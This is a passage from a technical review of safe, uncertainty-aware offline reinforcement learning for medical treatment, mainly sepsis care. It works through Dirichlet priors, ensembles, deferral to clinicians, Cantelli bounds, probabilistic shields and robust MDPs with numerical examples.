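In the sepsis model, the aleatoric figure adds almost no information beyond the survival probability v. The outcome is close to either 1 or 0, so its variance within a table is roughly v(1 − v). The epistemic figure is more useful, because estimates for two states can give the same expected survival but be based on very different amounts of evidence.

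### Choosing one policy for all the tables

Policy iteration finds the best policy for one table, but here there are many, so Valdettaro and Faisal look for the policy with the highest average value across them. The search starts with a policy that gives each treatment a probability in each state. The computer draws a batch of tables, calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the average value, adjusts the probabilities to raise it, and repeats with a new batch. It stops at a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might still be better.

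Oddly, averaging over tables can make a random policy the best fixed policy, as a casino example shows. A gambler pays 1 unit per turn and wins 10 if a play succeeds. Either every play wins or every play loses, with equal probability, and the gambler doesn't know which. Leaving immediately costs 1 unit. Always playing loses about 46 units on average, because the gambler never leaves the losing casino. The best fixed policy is to play with probability 0.69 each turn, which earns 1.34 units on average.

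A person would play once and leave after a loss. The fixed policy can't do this because it responds only to the current state, which is the same after a loss as before. A treatment policy has the same problem if its states don't record that a drug has already failed. Policies that learn during treatment would avoid this, but they are usually too hard to compute except in simple models, and Valdettaro and Faisal consider experimentation undesirable when the stakes are high.

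They tested the method on invented models with five states and five treatments, where they knew the true table and could measure each policy's actual performance. They used 250 models for each dataset size, from one to ten recorded outcomes per row. When records were scarce, their policy beat the best policy for the plug-in table and the best policy for the average posterior table. With more records the other two caught up, and the average-table policy was sometimes slightly better. The test conditions were favourable because the true tables came from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so an agent with that prior starts with the correct distribution over tables. Nobody can ensure this in a hospital.

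On the sepsis records, the new policy raised expected survival over the plug-in policy by about 2.1% on average across states, and by 17.8% in the state that gained most. Both figures were calculated under the same posterior that the optimiser used to choose the policy, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. They show that the choice of policy matters if the model is right. They also depend on a particular prior, which Valdettaro and Faisal adopted after a more obvious one failed.

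### Fifty-four imaginary patients

A row in the running example has three possible outcomes, but a row in the sepsis table has 752. Suppose that the ten patients in a row moved to two of those states, seven to one state and three to another. The prior adds one imaginary patient per state, so the row contains 752 imaginary patients and ten real ones. The 750 states that no real patient reached receive 750/762 of the posterior mass, or 98.4%. Death is one of those 750 states, so the estimated risk of death at the next decision is 1/762, or 0.13%.

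One possible remedy is to estimate the strength of the prior from the records. Among the candidate counts per state, Valdettaro and Faisal chose 0.072 because it made the recorded transitions most probable. Over 752 states, this adds up to 54 imaginary patients per row, while the AI Clinician's rows average only ten or eleven real transitions. In the row with ten patients, 84.2% of the posterior mass is on states that none of them reached. Valdettaro and Faisal report that under this posterior the agent treats transitions as essentially random.

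Fitting the count can't solve the problem because it only compares priors that give every next state the same count. But a patient with slightly low blood pressure is far more likely to move to a similar state than to profound shock.

This prior is most dangerous for the sickest patients. Valdettaro and Faisal describe a patient in a bad state with two treatment options. Doctors have tried one many times with rare success, while the other has only a few records, all of them failures. Suppose 450 of 500 patients died after the familiar treatment and the other 50 recovered, while all five patients given the rare treatment died. With the fitted prior, the estimated death risk is 81.2% for the familiar treatment and 8.6% for the rare one. The agent would choose the rare treatment because most of the patients in its row are imaginary ones from the prior, and nearly all of those survived. Valdettaro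 and Faisal found a state in the sepsis model where this was happening.

### How conservative is the sparse prior?

They use a sparse prior, which allows only the next states that appear in the records for each state and treatment, plus death, and adds one imaginary patient for each. The row with ten patients goes back to Dirichlet(8, 4, 1), with a death risk of 7.7% and a 95% credible bound of 22.1%. The treatment after which all five patients died now has a death risk of 100%.

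Valdettaro and Faisal call this model conservative because the only unseen outcome it allows is the worst one. A rare treatment can no longer gain value from healthy states that its patients never reached. The imaginary death adds 7.7 percentage points of risk to a row of ten survivors but only 0.1 to a row of a thousand, so the agent favours treatments with plenty of records.

However, the sparse prior also rules out bad outcomes. If none of the ten patients went into profound shock, then under the model the eleventh can't either, although the patient can die. Whether this makes the estimate more cautious depends on how the recorded next states compare with the unrecorded ones.

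Suppose that survival is 95% for patients who improve, 80% for those who stay the same, and 70% on average across the other 750 states. The treatment's expected survival is then 83.1% under the sparse prior and 73.2% under the fitted prior. For a much sicker patient, whose survival is 40% after improving and 20% after staying the same, with the other states still averaging 70%, the sparse prior gives 30.8% and the fitted prior 64.3%. The sparse prior therefore gives a much lower estimate for the sickest patients, for whom the fitted prior's estimate was dangerously high, but a higher estimate for patients who are doing fairly well.

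The sparse prior can even give a higher survival estimate than the raw counts. If nine of ten patients move to a state with 20% survival and one moves to a state with 90% survival, the raw counts give 27% and the sparse prior gives 29.2%. The imaginary patient in the good state raises the estimate more than the imaginary death lowers it.

The prior also lowers the estimated death risk when survivors' outcomes are more scattered. If ten survivors all reach the same state, the estimated risk is 1/12, or 8.3%. If they reach ten different states, the row has nine more imaginary patients, and the estimate falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. Yet such scattered outcomes suggest that the next patient may well reach a state that none of the ten did.

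This happens because the modeller chooses the list of outcomes after looking at the records. The posterior then gives every other outcome zero probability, and its credible bounds don't account for the chance that the list is incomplete. After five deaths in five patients, the posterior has no epistemic uncertainty, although by Carter and Woolson's formula the chance of survival could be as high as 45.1%. Valdettaro and Faisal acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the prior and leave the best choice to future work. They mention, as one possibility, a hierarchical prior in which the set of feasible next states is estimated from the data, which would at least give unseen outcomes some probability.

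### Networks that agree with each other

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) came before the posterior method and used an ensemble of neural networks to try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Each network predicts the range of outcomes for a treatment as a list of quantiles. Disagreement between networks counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the spread between quantiles as aleatoric uncertainty. On the 752-state sepsis model, epistemic uncertainty was high only in states with few visits, as one would hope.

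Valdettaro and Faisal (Faisal worked on both papers) reached a less encouraging conclusion. They trained the ensemble on datasets of different sizes to evaluate a fixed policy in a gridworld, a toy model in which an agent moves between squares. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty always ended up small, even when the data contained only 25 transitions and the gridworld had 80 possible ones. With their own method, the uncertainty shrank as the data grew.

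The difference arises because the networks train on transitions simulated from a plug-in table, and researchers can simulate as many as they like. With enough training, the networks' outputs agree on what the table implies, whether or not the table is right. This may also explain the encouraging sepsis result. Festor and colleagues describe their visit counts as coming from the retrospective data, but according to the caption of their plot, they sampled the visits from the learned policy. If the caption is correct, the plot shows that the networks' outputs agreed most where the networks had trained most.

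The distinction matters because they suggest that clinicians could concentrate on patients with high uncertainty and leave the rest to the AI. If the ensemble's uncertainty becomes low regardless of the data, some of the patients left to the AI will be in states with almost no records.

### When the evidence justifies leaving usual practice

An agent can also use the posterior to decide when to follow the doctors instead of its own calculations. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) builds a hypothesis test into the planning. The agent works backwards from the last decision. In each state, it uses half of the drawn tables to pick the treatment that most often comes out best. It then uses the other half to calculate the share of tables in which that treatment is no better than the doctors' most common one.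 If this share is below a threshold α, the agent switches to the treatment it picked; otherwise it keeps the doctors' treatment.

Suppose doctors usually give fluid to patients in the woman's state, and there are enough records to know that the death risk with fluid is 5%. If the agent considers only the next decision, the posterior probability that the vasopressor is worse is 0.95¹², or 54%, so it chooses fluid. The table shows what would change this choice, using the sparse prior and two recorded outcomes among the survivors.

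| Rule for switching to the vasopressor | With ten survivors, fluid's risk must exceed | If fluid's risk is 5%, survivors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower posterior mean risk | 7.7% | 18 |
| Test with α = 0.10 | 17.5% | 43 |
| Test with α = 0.05 | 22.1% | 57 |
| Test with α = 0.01 | 31.9% | 88 |

With α at 0.05, the agent switches only if fluid is riskier than the vasopressor's 95% credible bound. This rule is sensible if departing from usual practice needs special justification. But if the vasopressor's true risk is 2%, giving fluid instead causes about three extra deaths per hundred patients. Sonabend-W and colleagues point out that failing the test doesn't mean the doctors' treatment is better. And if doctors follow the agent's advice, the 57 survivors it needs may never appear in the records.

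Using separate tables for the vote and the test gives only limited protection, because both sets come from the same posterior, which is based on the same patients. If some patients did well by luck, their treatment is more likely both to win the vote and to pass the test, and only the prior counteracts this.

Sonabend-W and colleagues first tested the method on Riverswim, a toy problem with six states in which an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. With only 200 recorded episodes, the method did well whether the recorded behaviour was careful or noisy. Copying the expert also worked, but other learning methods generally failed when the records contained little variety.

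They then applied it to 12,991 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 1,000 states, 25 treatments and a reward based on organ function. The resulting policy hardly departed from what doctors did. They concluded that the data do not support a policy that does better than the doctors, though an agent that ignores uncertainty could do much worse. The AI Clinician's developers used the same database but reported a large improvement over doctors.

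This doesn't prove that the doctors were close to optimal. The training data contain about four transitions for every pair of state and treatment. If the prior added one imaginary transition to each of the 1,000 next states, nearly all treatments would appear to lead to the same random mixture of states, and hardly any could pass the test. Keeping to usual practice would still be the safer response, but the reason would be the prior.

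Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) came close to the opposite conclusion in a different analysis of MIMIC-III, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They used the bootstrap to sort treatments into accepted, rejected and unobserved, and judged 69.9% of the doctors' recorded decisions to be suboptimal with 99% confidence. Their model had 200 states and 30 treatments, which gives about 56 transitions per row, so they had more evidence for each comparison.

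But the confidence level probably overstates what they knew. They compared treatments with a rank-sum test, apparently on the bootstrap results. The result of such a test becomes more significant as the computer draws more resamples, even with the same number of patients. They also found that their agent was biased against aggressive treatment, because doctors give more treatment to patients who are more likely to die. They reduced this bias by building states whose patients were more alike, but neither a bootstrap nor a posterior can detect the bias from the counts. In the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients, a test against any treatment with a few deaths would approve the vasopressor for everyone with near certainty.

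### Handing the decision back to a doctor

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start from the opposite default. Their agent follows a fixed AI policy and hands a decision to a clinician when the policy looks likely to do worse. It defers if

P(V(AI now) < V(clinician now) − c) > τ

where c is the cost of using the clinician's time and τ is the tolerated probability of a worse outcome. Both values allow for further deferrals later in the stay, so the rule compares deferring now with waiting one more step. This allows the agent to call a doctor while the patient is still stable, if the AI policy is about to lead the patient into trouble.

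For the ten patients, with fluid's risk at 5% and c at zero, the probability that the vasopressor is worse is again 54%, so the agent defers if τ is 0.5. If a doctor's time is worth two percentage points of death risk, the agent instead uses the probability that the vasopressor's risk exceeds 7%. That probability is 42%, so the agent goes ahead. When c is zero and τ equals α, the rule for a single decision is essentially the test from the previous section.

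Joshi and colleagues estimate a separate Dirichlet posterior for each time step, because a patient's response to treatment may change. They test the rule on an artificial problem, on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes whose response to insulin gradually changes, and in two case studies using HIV treatment records. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between the rows.

| Test | AI policy alone | Clinician policy alone | With deferral | Decisions deferred | With deferral, one drawn table |
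|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% | 8.01 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% | 36.68 |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% | 9.31 |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% | 6.49 |

The combination scored higher than either policy alone, because each did well in some situations where the other did poorly. In the first HIV case, its advantage over the clinician policy was within the margin of error. The HIV values are also estimates, since nobody treated patients with these policies.

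The last column shows the results when the agent draws a single table and treats it as the truth. This made little difference in the two simulations, but in the first HIV case the value fell from 14.79 to 9.31. For one patient in each simulation, Joshi and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty accounted for only about 1% of the total variance at the first deferral. So the benefit of a posterior depends heavily on how well the data already determine the table, and it seems to help most with real records.

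### Staying with well-supported treatments

A cruder safeguard keeps the agent away from treatments with few records, as the AI Clinician did with its threshold of five. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) explains that an agent learning from records must not assign values to treatments that the data don't contain. It cites batch-constrained Q-learning, which confines the agent to treatments resembling those in the records.

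*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) takes a more flexible approach. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several treatments, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. With *N* proposals, the agent can pick a treatment at most *N* times as often as the imitation model would. For example, with eight proposals, a treatment the imitation model would choose once in a thousand decisions gets picked at most 0.8% of the time. This limits the damage when a treatment's value is wildly overestimated, but the limit depends on how often clinicians choose the treatment, not on how many patients have had it.

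Restricting treatments may not be enough, because a series of ordinary treatments can lead to a condition that no recorded patient was in. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore also restrict states in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. On 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III, this restriction raised their policy's agreement with doctors' decisions from almost zero to 55%. They estimate that the policy would reduce mortality from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%.

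That estimate comes from past records, so it has all the problems of off-policy evaluation, and no trial has tested it. Yan and colleagues also give a theorem about how reliably their method stays within the data, but its sample-size condition looks too weak. For a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the printed formula requires only 13 pairs of states and treatments. It seems to square the sample size where the standard Hoeffding inequality squares the tolerance, and the standard version would require about 15,000 pairs. The theorem also covers a different classifier from the one they used in their experiments.

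Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, apply a count threshold to a much smaller dataset, with records from 78 children. ECMO is a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, and sometimes the heart. The agent can raise, lower or leave alone each of four machine and ventilator settings. The researchers group similar states and count how often clinicians made each choice. The agent can favour a choice only if clinicians made it at least 5, 10 or 15 times, depending on the version.

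Suppose clinicians raised the oxygen flow 4 times in a group of similar states, lowered it 16 times and left it alone 80 times. Because 4 is below the threshold of 10, the agent still raises the flow 4% of the time, as the clinicians did. The other 96% of the time, it takes whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated value. In the study, the policy with this constraint disagreed with clinicians 71% less than one without it, and had a higher estimated value than a policy that only imitated them. It also did better on the study's combined score, but half of that score measures agreement with clinicians, which the constraint is designed to increase.

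The threshold does not depend on how the patients fared. Ten patients would meet a threshold of 10, but even if all of them survived, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of death would be 25.9%. With 15 patients and no deaths, it would be 18.1%. The bounds are even less reliable when the counts are hourly, because each child contributed 80 hours on average and all the records behind a choice could come from one child.

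Copying how often clinicians choose each treatment is also different from handing the decision to a clinician. In the example of sturdy and frail patients, an agent that copies the doctors' frequencies gives the vasopressor to a random half of the patients instead of the sturdy half, which kills 10% of all patients. Deferral as Joshi and colleagues define it can avoid these deaths if the doctor who takes over can see which patients are frail.

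## Bounding the chance of reaching a dangerous state within a few steps

A count threshold allows any treatment that was given often enough, regardless of how the patients fared. Mitta and colleagues also take outcomes into account. They designed their method for agents that learn while acting, such as robots that work near people. Before acting, the agent estimates each action's chance of leading to a dangerous state within *m* steps, computes an upper bound on that chance, and discards actions whose bound exceeds a limit. It updates its Dirichlet counts after every step, so the bounds change as it learns.

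Hospitals don't allow such experiments on patients, but the bound needs only counts and a prior, so an agent could also compute it from old records.

### Working backwards from danger

The calculation starts from the last step. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a dangerous state and 0 in any other. With *n* + 1 steps left, the risk of giving treatment *a* in a safe state *s* is

Rₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) Rₙ(s′)

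Here p̄ is the posterior mean of each transition probability, and Rₙ(s′) is the risk of whichever treatment looks safest in state s′ with *n* steps left. Repeating this calculation *m* times gives the *m*-step risk.

In the running example, the posterior is Dirichlet(8, 4, 1) and death is the dangerous state. Suppose again that patients who improve are out of danger and those who stay the same get the vasopressor a second time. The two-step risk is 1/13 + 4/13 × 1/13, or 10.1%.

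The exact posterior mean is 9.9%. The formula multiplies the average chance of staying the same by the average chance of dying, as if the two were unrelated. But they belong to the same row, which has to add up to 1, so in tables where death is more likely, staying the same tends to be less likely. For two outcomes *i* and *j* in one row, the covariance is

Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) = −αᵢαⱼ / (α₀² (α₀ + 1))

For staying the same and dying it is −0.0017, which is exactly the gap between the two figures.

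### How uncertain is the two-step risk?

Mitta and colleagues also want the variance of the risk, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. They use a first-order approximation, which replaces the risk formula with a straight line near the posterior means. They then need only the slope for each probability, which is how much the risk changes with a small change in that probability.

Raising the death probability by one percentage point raises the two-step risk by 17/13 of a point, because some patients face that probability twice. Raising the probability of staying the same by one point adds only 1/13 of a point. The approximate variance combines these slopes with the variances and covariance from the Dirichlet posterior:

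(17/13)² × 0.00507 + (1/13)² × 0.01522 − 2 × (17/13) × (1/13) × 0.00169 = 0.0084

The exact variance is 0.0080, so the approximation is slightly too cautious in this case. It can also underestimate the variance. Suppose a patient can die only after going into shock. None of the ten patients treated before shock went into it, and none of the ten treated in shock died. If the risk of going into shock and the risk of dying once in shock each have the same posterior as the death risk in the running example, the approximation is 30% too low, because it ignores the possibility that both risks are high at once.

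Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, but only if the agent tries every action in every reachable state infinitely often. The theorem gives no estimate of the error after, for example, ten patients.

### Cantelli's inequality

To turn a mean and a variance into an upper bound, they use Cantelli's inequality. For any quantity, whatever its distribution, the probability is at least *C* that it lies at or below

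mean + standard deviation × √(C / (1 − C))

At 95% confidence the square root is 4.36. For one step, the mean risk is 7.7% and the standard deviation is 7.1 percentage points, so the bound is 38.7%. The exact credible bound is 22.1%.

The inequality is so loose because it must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. The worst of them gives a 5% chance that the risk is 38.7% and a 95% chance that it is 6.1%. Under the actual posterior, which is smooth and falls off quickly, the risk has only a 0.3% chance of exceeding 38.7%.

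| Risk of death | Approximate mean | Exact mean | Cantelli 95% bound | Exact 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the next decision | 7.7% | 7.7% | 38.7% | 22.1% |
| Within two decisions | 10.1% | 9.9% | 50.1% | 28.0% |
| Before improving, however long that takes | 11.1% | 11.1% | 55.1% | 31.2% |

In this example the means agree almost perfectly, and nearly all the excess in the bound comes from Cantelli's inequality. This looseness can sometimes compensate for an underestimated variance. In the example of shock followed by death, the approximate variance is too small, but the resulting bound of 4.0% is still above the exact credible bound of 2.3%.

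As long as nobody dies, Cantelli's bound for a single decision stays at about 1.8 times the exact bound, even as more data comes in. Under the prior used here, the exact bound falls below 10% after 27 survivors, and Cantelli's does after 50.

An agent could avoid most of this by sampling many tables, as Valdettaro and Faisal do, and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting risks. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) takes a similar approach, using quantiles of the Dirichlet posterior. Cantelli's inequality is faster, which may matter for a robot that moves several times a second, but a treatment decision every four hours leaves plenty of time for sampling.

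### The blocking rule

The full method combines two learners. The first uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward without a transition table. The second keeps the Dirichlet counts and computes the bounds. An action is allowed if its bound is at or below a maximum risk, and the first learner chooses among the allowed actions, favouring those with high estimated reward. If no action meets this limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

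The required confidence *C* falls towards zero as the agent visits a state more often, so the bound gradually shrinks to the mean. This lets the agent try actions it would have refused at first. With a limit of 10%, the agent would allow the vasopressor only once *C* had fallen to 9.5%. The posterior probability that the one-step risk is below 10% is 72%, so *C* makes the agent seem more reckless than it is.

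A worse problem for medicine is that *C* depends on visits to the state, regardless of which treatment the patients received. If doctors have seen a thousand patients in the woman's state but never given any of them a certain drug, the agent eventually judges that drug by its prior mean alone. With three possible outcomes and one imaginary patient for each, that mean is 33%, and the drug stays blocked. With the 752 next states of the sepsis model, it is 1/752, or 0.13%, and the drug would pass almost any limit. There is no reason to lower *C* at all when the agent works from fixed records.

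*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) treats missing data more strictly. Its confidence bounds hold for all states and time steps at once, and the margin of error is infinite wherever there are no relevant data. A treatment nobody has tried could not satisfy a rule based on such a bound.

### A slippery bridge and a ghost

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on two simulated games. Neither experiment was clinical.

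In the first experiment, an agent crosses a narrow bridge on a 20 × 20 grid with dangerous squares on both sides. Each move goes in the intended direction 96% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. The agent can recognise dangerous squares up to two steps away and calculates risk over two steps. The researchers compared three priors. The flat prior has one imaginary observation for each outcome. The weak prior has 12 for the intended direction and one for each alternative. The strong prior has 96 for the intended direction and one for each alternative, which matches the true probabilities. The baseline was Q-learning with a penalty for entering danger. The results below are averages over ten agents with five actions each. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time.

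| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Crossed the bridge | Entered danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 33% | 500 | 80.9% | 10.8% |
| Flat | 1% | 1,500 | 33.7% | 27.9% |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 84.9% | 6.4% |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 76.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 81.5% | 2.9% |
| Strong | 0.33% | 500 | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| None (Q-learning) | none | 1,500 | 27.6% | 66.0% |

Every version of the cautious agent entered dangerous squares less often than Q-learning did. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the cautious agent had information about which nearby squares were dangerous, while Q-learning could learn this only by entering them.

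The second row is the most useful for medicine. With a flat prior, tightening the limit from 33% to 1% made the agent enter danger more often. Near a dangerous square, the flat prior puts every action's risk above 1%, so the agent falls back on the action with the lowest mean risk. At first, all the actions look equally risky, so it picks one at random. If nothing bad happens, that action looks slightly safer than the untried ones, and the agent chooses it on every later visit. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay on the same square until it slipped off.

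The same thing could happen with treatments. When none meets a strict limit, how well patients are protected depends on the fallback rule. In the running example, an untried treatment has a mean death risk of 33%. After one patient survives it, the mean falls to 25%, which is enough to make it the fallback even if a better treatment is available.

With a 1% limit, the strong prior led to 14.4 accidents per agent and the weak prior to 0.5, even though the strong prior was correct. With the strong prior, the agent correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping into an adjacent dangerous square, so the limit allowed it to walk next to one. With the weak prior, the estimate was 6.25%, which kept the agent away. This overestimate helped because there was a safer route. With nine actions instead of five, agents using the weak prior and the same limit crossed the bridge in only 3.5% of episodes and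 still entered danger in 2.9%.

The second game was Pac-Man, with about 4,000 states, a flat prior and a maximum risk of 33%. An agent that looked two steps ahead lost 77 of 311 games, and one that looked three steps ahead lost 68 of 275. Q-learning lost all 1,500. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the longer horizon may have helped, or may have raised every risk estimate and so acted like a stricter limit. It's not really possible to tell which from this experiment, because there was only one run of each agent, and each run stopped once the agent's success rate passed 75%, so both agents lost about a quarter of their games by design.

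### Danger has to be recognisable in time

Death is easy to recognise, but the method counts it only if it occurs within the horizon. With four-hour steps, a two-step risk covers eight hours, whereas the AI Clinician's reward depended on survival to 90 days. Excess fluid that damages the lungs over several days would look harmless over eight hours.

Shields are programs that block an agent's riskier actions, and they can fail badly if they don't look far enough ahead. In one of the five test environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can lead to an unsafe state. The shield was supposed to limit the risk to 5%. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes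 when the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, and in none when it looked 100 steps ahead.

A hospital could keep the horizon short by also marking states that often precede death, such as profound shock, as dangerous. The bound would then limit the chance of shock, and someone would have to decide how low blood pressure must fall to count as shock. But the recursion gives a dangerous state a risk of 1 under every treatment, so the rule could not help choose a treatment for patients already in shock, who most need a good decision.

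### The safest later treatment may not be the one given

The recursion assumes that after the first action the agent always takes the action it believes is safest. Mitta and colleagues compare this to someone learning to fly a model helicopter, who tries something slightly risky and then lands. However, at the next step their agent may take any allowed action, not just the safest, and it favours those with high reward.

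Suppose the limit is 10% and, for simplicity, the agent uses mean risks. It gives the woman a vasopressor now and assumes that, if she stays the same, she will get fluid next, with a 5% risk of death. The two-step risk is 7.7% + 4/13 × 5%, or 9.2%, which is within the limit. Four hours later she is no better, and the agent chooses a different treatment with a risk of 9%, which is also within the limit. The two decisions together carried a risk of 10.5%, which is over it.

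The limit also applies to each decision separately, so the risk can accumulate. If each of 18 decisions over 72 hours carries a 1% risk of death, the total risk is 16.5%. A septic patient has no equivalent of landing the helicopter, because the infection continues whatever the agent does.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems in principle. Its shield gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Each action must leave enough of the budget for whatever might happen next, so the total risk stays below the limit even if the agent never chooses the safest action. For treatment, this guarantee is more meaningful than a bound over a few steps, because patients and doctors care about whether the patient survives the whole stay.

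### Shields built from records

Most shields assume that limited data isn't a problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety to be known, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. An early exception is *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020), which uses Dirichlet counts to keep updating a shield for traffic lights.

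Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the approximate mean and variance with exact confidence intervals, which extend the calculation behind the 25.9% bound to any number of deaths. They widen the intervals so that they all hold at once with 95% confidence. In three simulated games, shields built on plug-in estimates often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate samples, while the new shields met it.

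This requires a great deal of data. If each of the AI Clinician's 18,750 rows had three possible next states, the simultaneous upper bound on the death risk after ten consecutive survivors would be 76.8%. Bringing it below 10% would take 139 consecutive survivors. The researchers had a simulator that could supply up to 20,000 samples per row, but with the smallest samples they sometimes couldn't build a shield.

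Brorholt and colleagues collect data by having their agent ignore the shield and pick a random action 5% of the time. Otherwise, a cautious shield could block a safe action forever, because the agent would never gather the evidence that the action is safe. Over 18 treatment decisions, 60% of patients would get at least one random treatment. An ethics committee would not approve that, but without random exploration, the agent can learn about blocked treatments only when doctors try them.

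*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) comes closest to a hospital's situation because it builds the shield entirely from existing records. The shield blocks an action if any transition probabilities within the confidence intervals would put the action's risk above the limit. Where records are scarce, the agent imitates the behaviour in the data, excluding blocked actions. The researchers tested the method on four simulated, non-clinical problems, with 1,000 runs each. On a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it.

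The method still needs a complete list of the possible transitions, including every route to an unsafe state, and the records alone can't supply one. The safety theorem also assumes that some action always meets the limit. For a patient in severe septic shock, perhaps no treatment would meet it, even if the agent knew the transition table exactly. When no action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues allow the one that comes closest, along with any that are nearly as good. In a hospital, handing the decision to a doctor would make more sense.

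## Planning against the worst plausible patient model

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies the worst-case reasoning behind Galesloot and colleagues' shield to the choice of a whole policy. For each row of the transition table, the modeller defines a confidence set containing every version compatible with the records. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the tables these sets allow. Valdettaro and Faisal instead looked for the policy with the highest posterior expected value.

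### How far the true row can be from the counts

A common way to build the set uses the L1 distance between two rows, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Let p̂ be the row of observed frequencies from *n* independent patients, and let *S* be the number of possible next states. Weissman and co-authors proved that

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) e^(−nε²/2)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the radius of a 95% confidence set:

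ε = √((2/n) × ln((2^S − 2) / 0.05))

For ten patients and three outcomes, the radius is √(0.2 × ln 120), or about 0.98. Adding probability to one outcome means taking it from another, and both changes count towards the distance, so the probability of death can rise by at most half the radius. In the worst case, the plug-in row (0.7, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.211, 0.3, 0.489), which raises the risk of death from zero to 48.9%.

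This is more than twice the credible bound of 22.1%. Part of the gap arises because the L1 bound protects against errors in all six ways of grouping the three outcomes, although only death matters here. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to death alone, gives 38.7%. That is still loose, because the inequality allows as much error around a frequency of 0 as around one half, even though counts vary much less when the true risk is close to 0. The exact confidence bound accounts for this and gives 25.9%, and the remaining gap between 25.9% and 22.1% comes from the prior.

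The L1 set falls further behind the exact bound as data grows, because its radius shrinks only with the square root of *n*. If nobody dies, the L1 set needs 958 patients to bring the worst-case risk under 5%, while the exact bound needs 59. The L1 set performs even worse when there are many possible outcomes. With the sepsis model's 752 next states, a row needs 263 transitions before the L1 set rules anything out, and the AI Clinician's average row had ten or eleven.

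### The robust recursion

Once each row has a set, the Bellman equation needs one change:

V(s) = r(s) + γ max_a min_{p ∈ U(s, a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′)

Here U(s, a) is the set for treatment *a* in state *s*. Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, called nature, that sees the treatment and picks the worst row for it. The minimum is easy to compute with an L1 set. Nature moves an amount of probability equal to half the radius to the next state with the lowest value, taking it first from the next state with the highest value.

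Suppose again that patients who stay the same keep getting the vasopressor until they improve or die. The worst row is the same each time, so the risk of eventually dying is 0.489 / (0.489 + 0.211), or 69.9%. The exact credible bound for the same risk is 31.2%.

The recursion assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst row for each state can be chosen independently of the rows for other states. The computer can then work backwards and solve one small problem per row. Without this assumption, the choice in one state may limit the choices in later ones, and the problem can't be split up this way. Zhang, Steimle and Denton (2015), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, also let the worst-case table change from one decision to the next. They point out that if the same table must apply throughout, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves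 every large case in a reasonable time.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable but exaggerates the risk. Suppose a patient passes through ten different states, and in each one the records contain 100 patients who got the recommended treatment and survived. With the prior from the running example, the credible bound for each state is 2.89%. If all ten risks are at their bounds, the patient's total risk is 25.5%. But if the errors in the ten rows are independent, the risks are very unlikely to all be that high, and the exact 95% credible bound on the total risk is 14.3%.

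Independence is also an assumption. If one unrecorded cause, such as frailty, pushed the errors in all ten rows up or down together, 25.5% would be the right bound.

### Moving patients to intensive care early

Patients on an ordinary ward sometimes crash, meaning they deteriorate so fast that they need an emergency transfer to intensive care. In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) used a robust MDP to decide which patients to transfer before they crash. They had records of 296,381 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California and kept 174,632, all for medical patients admitted through the emergency department.

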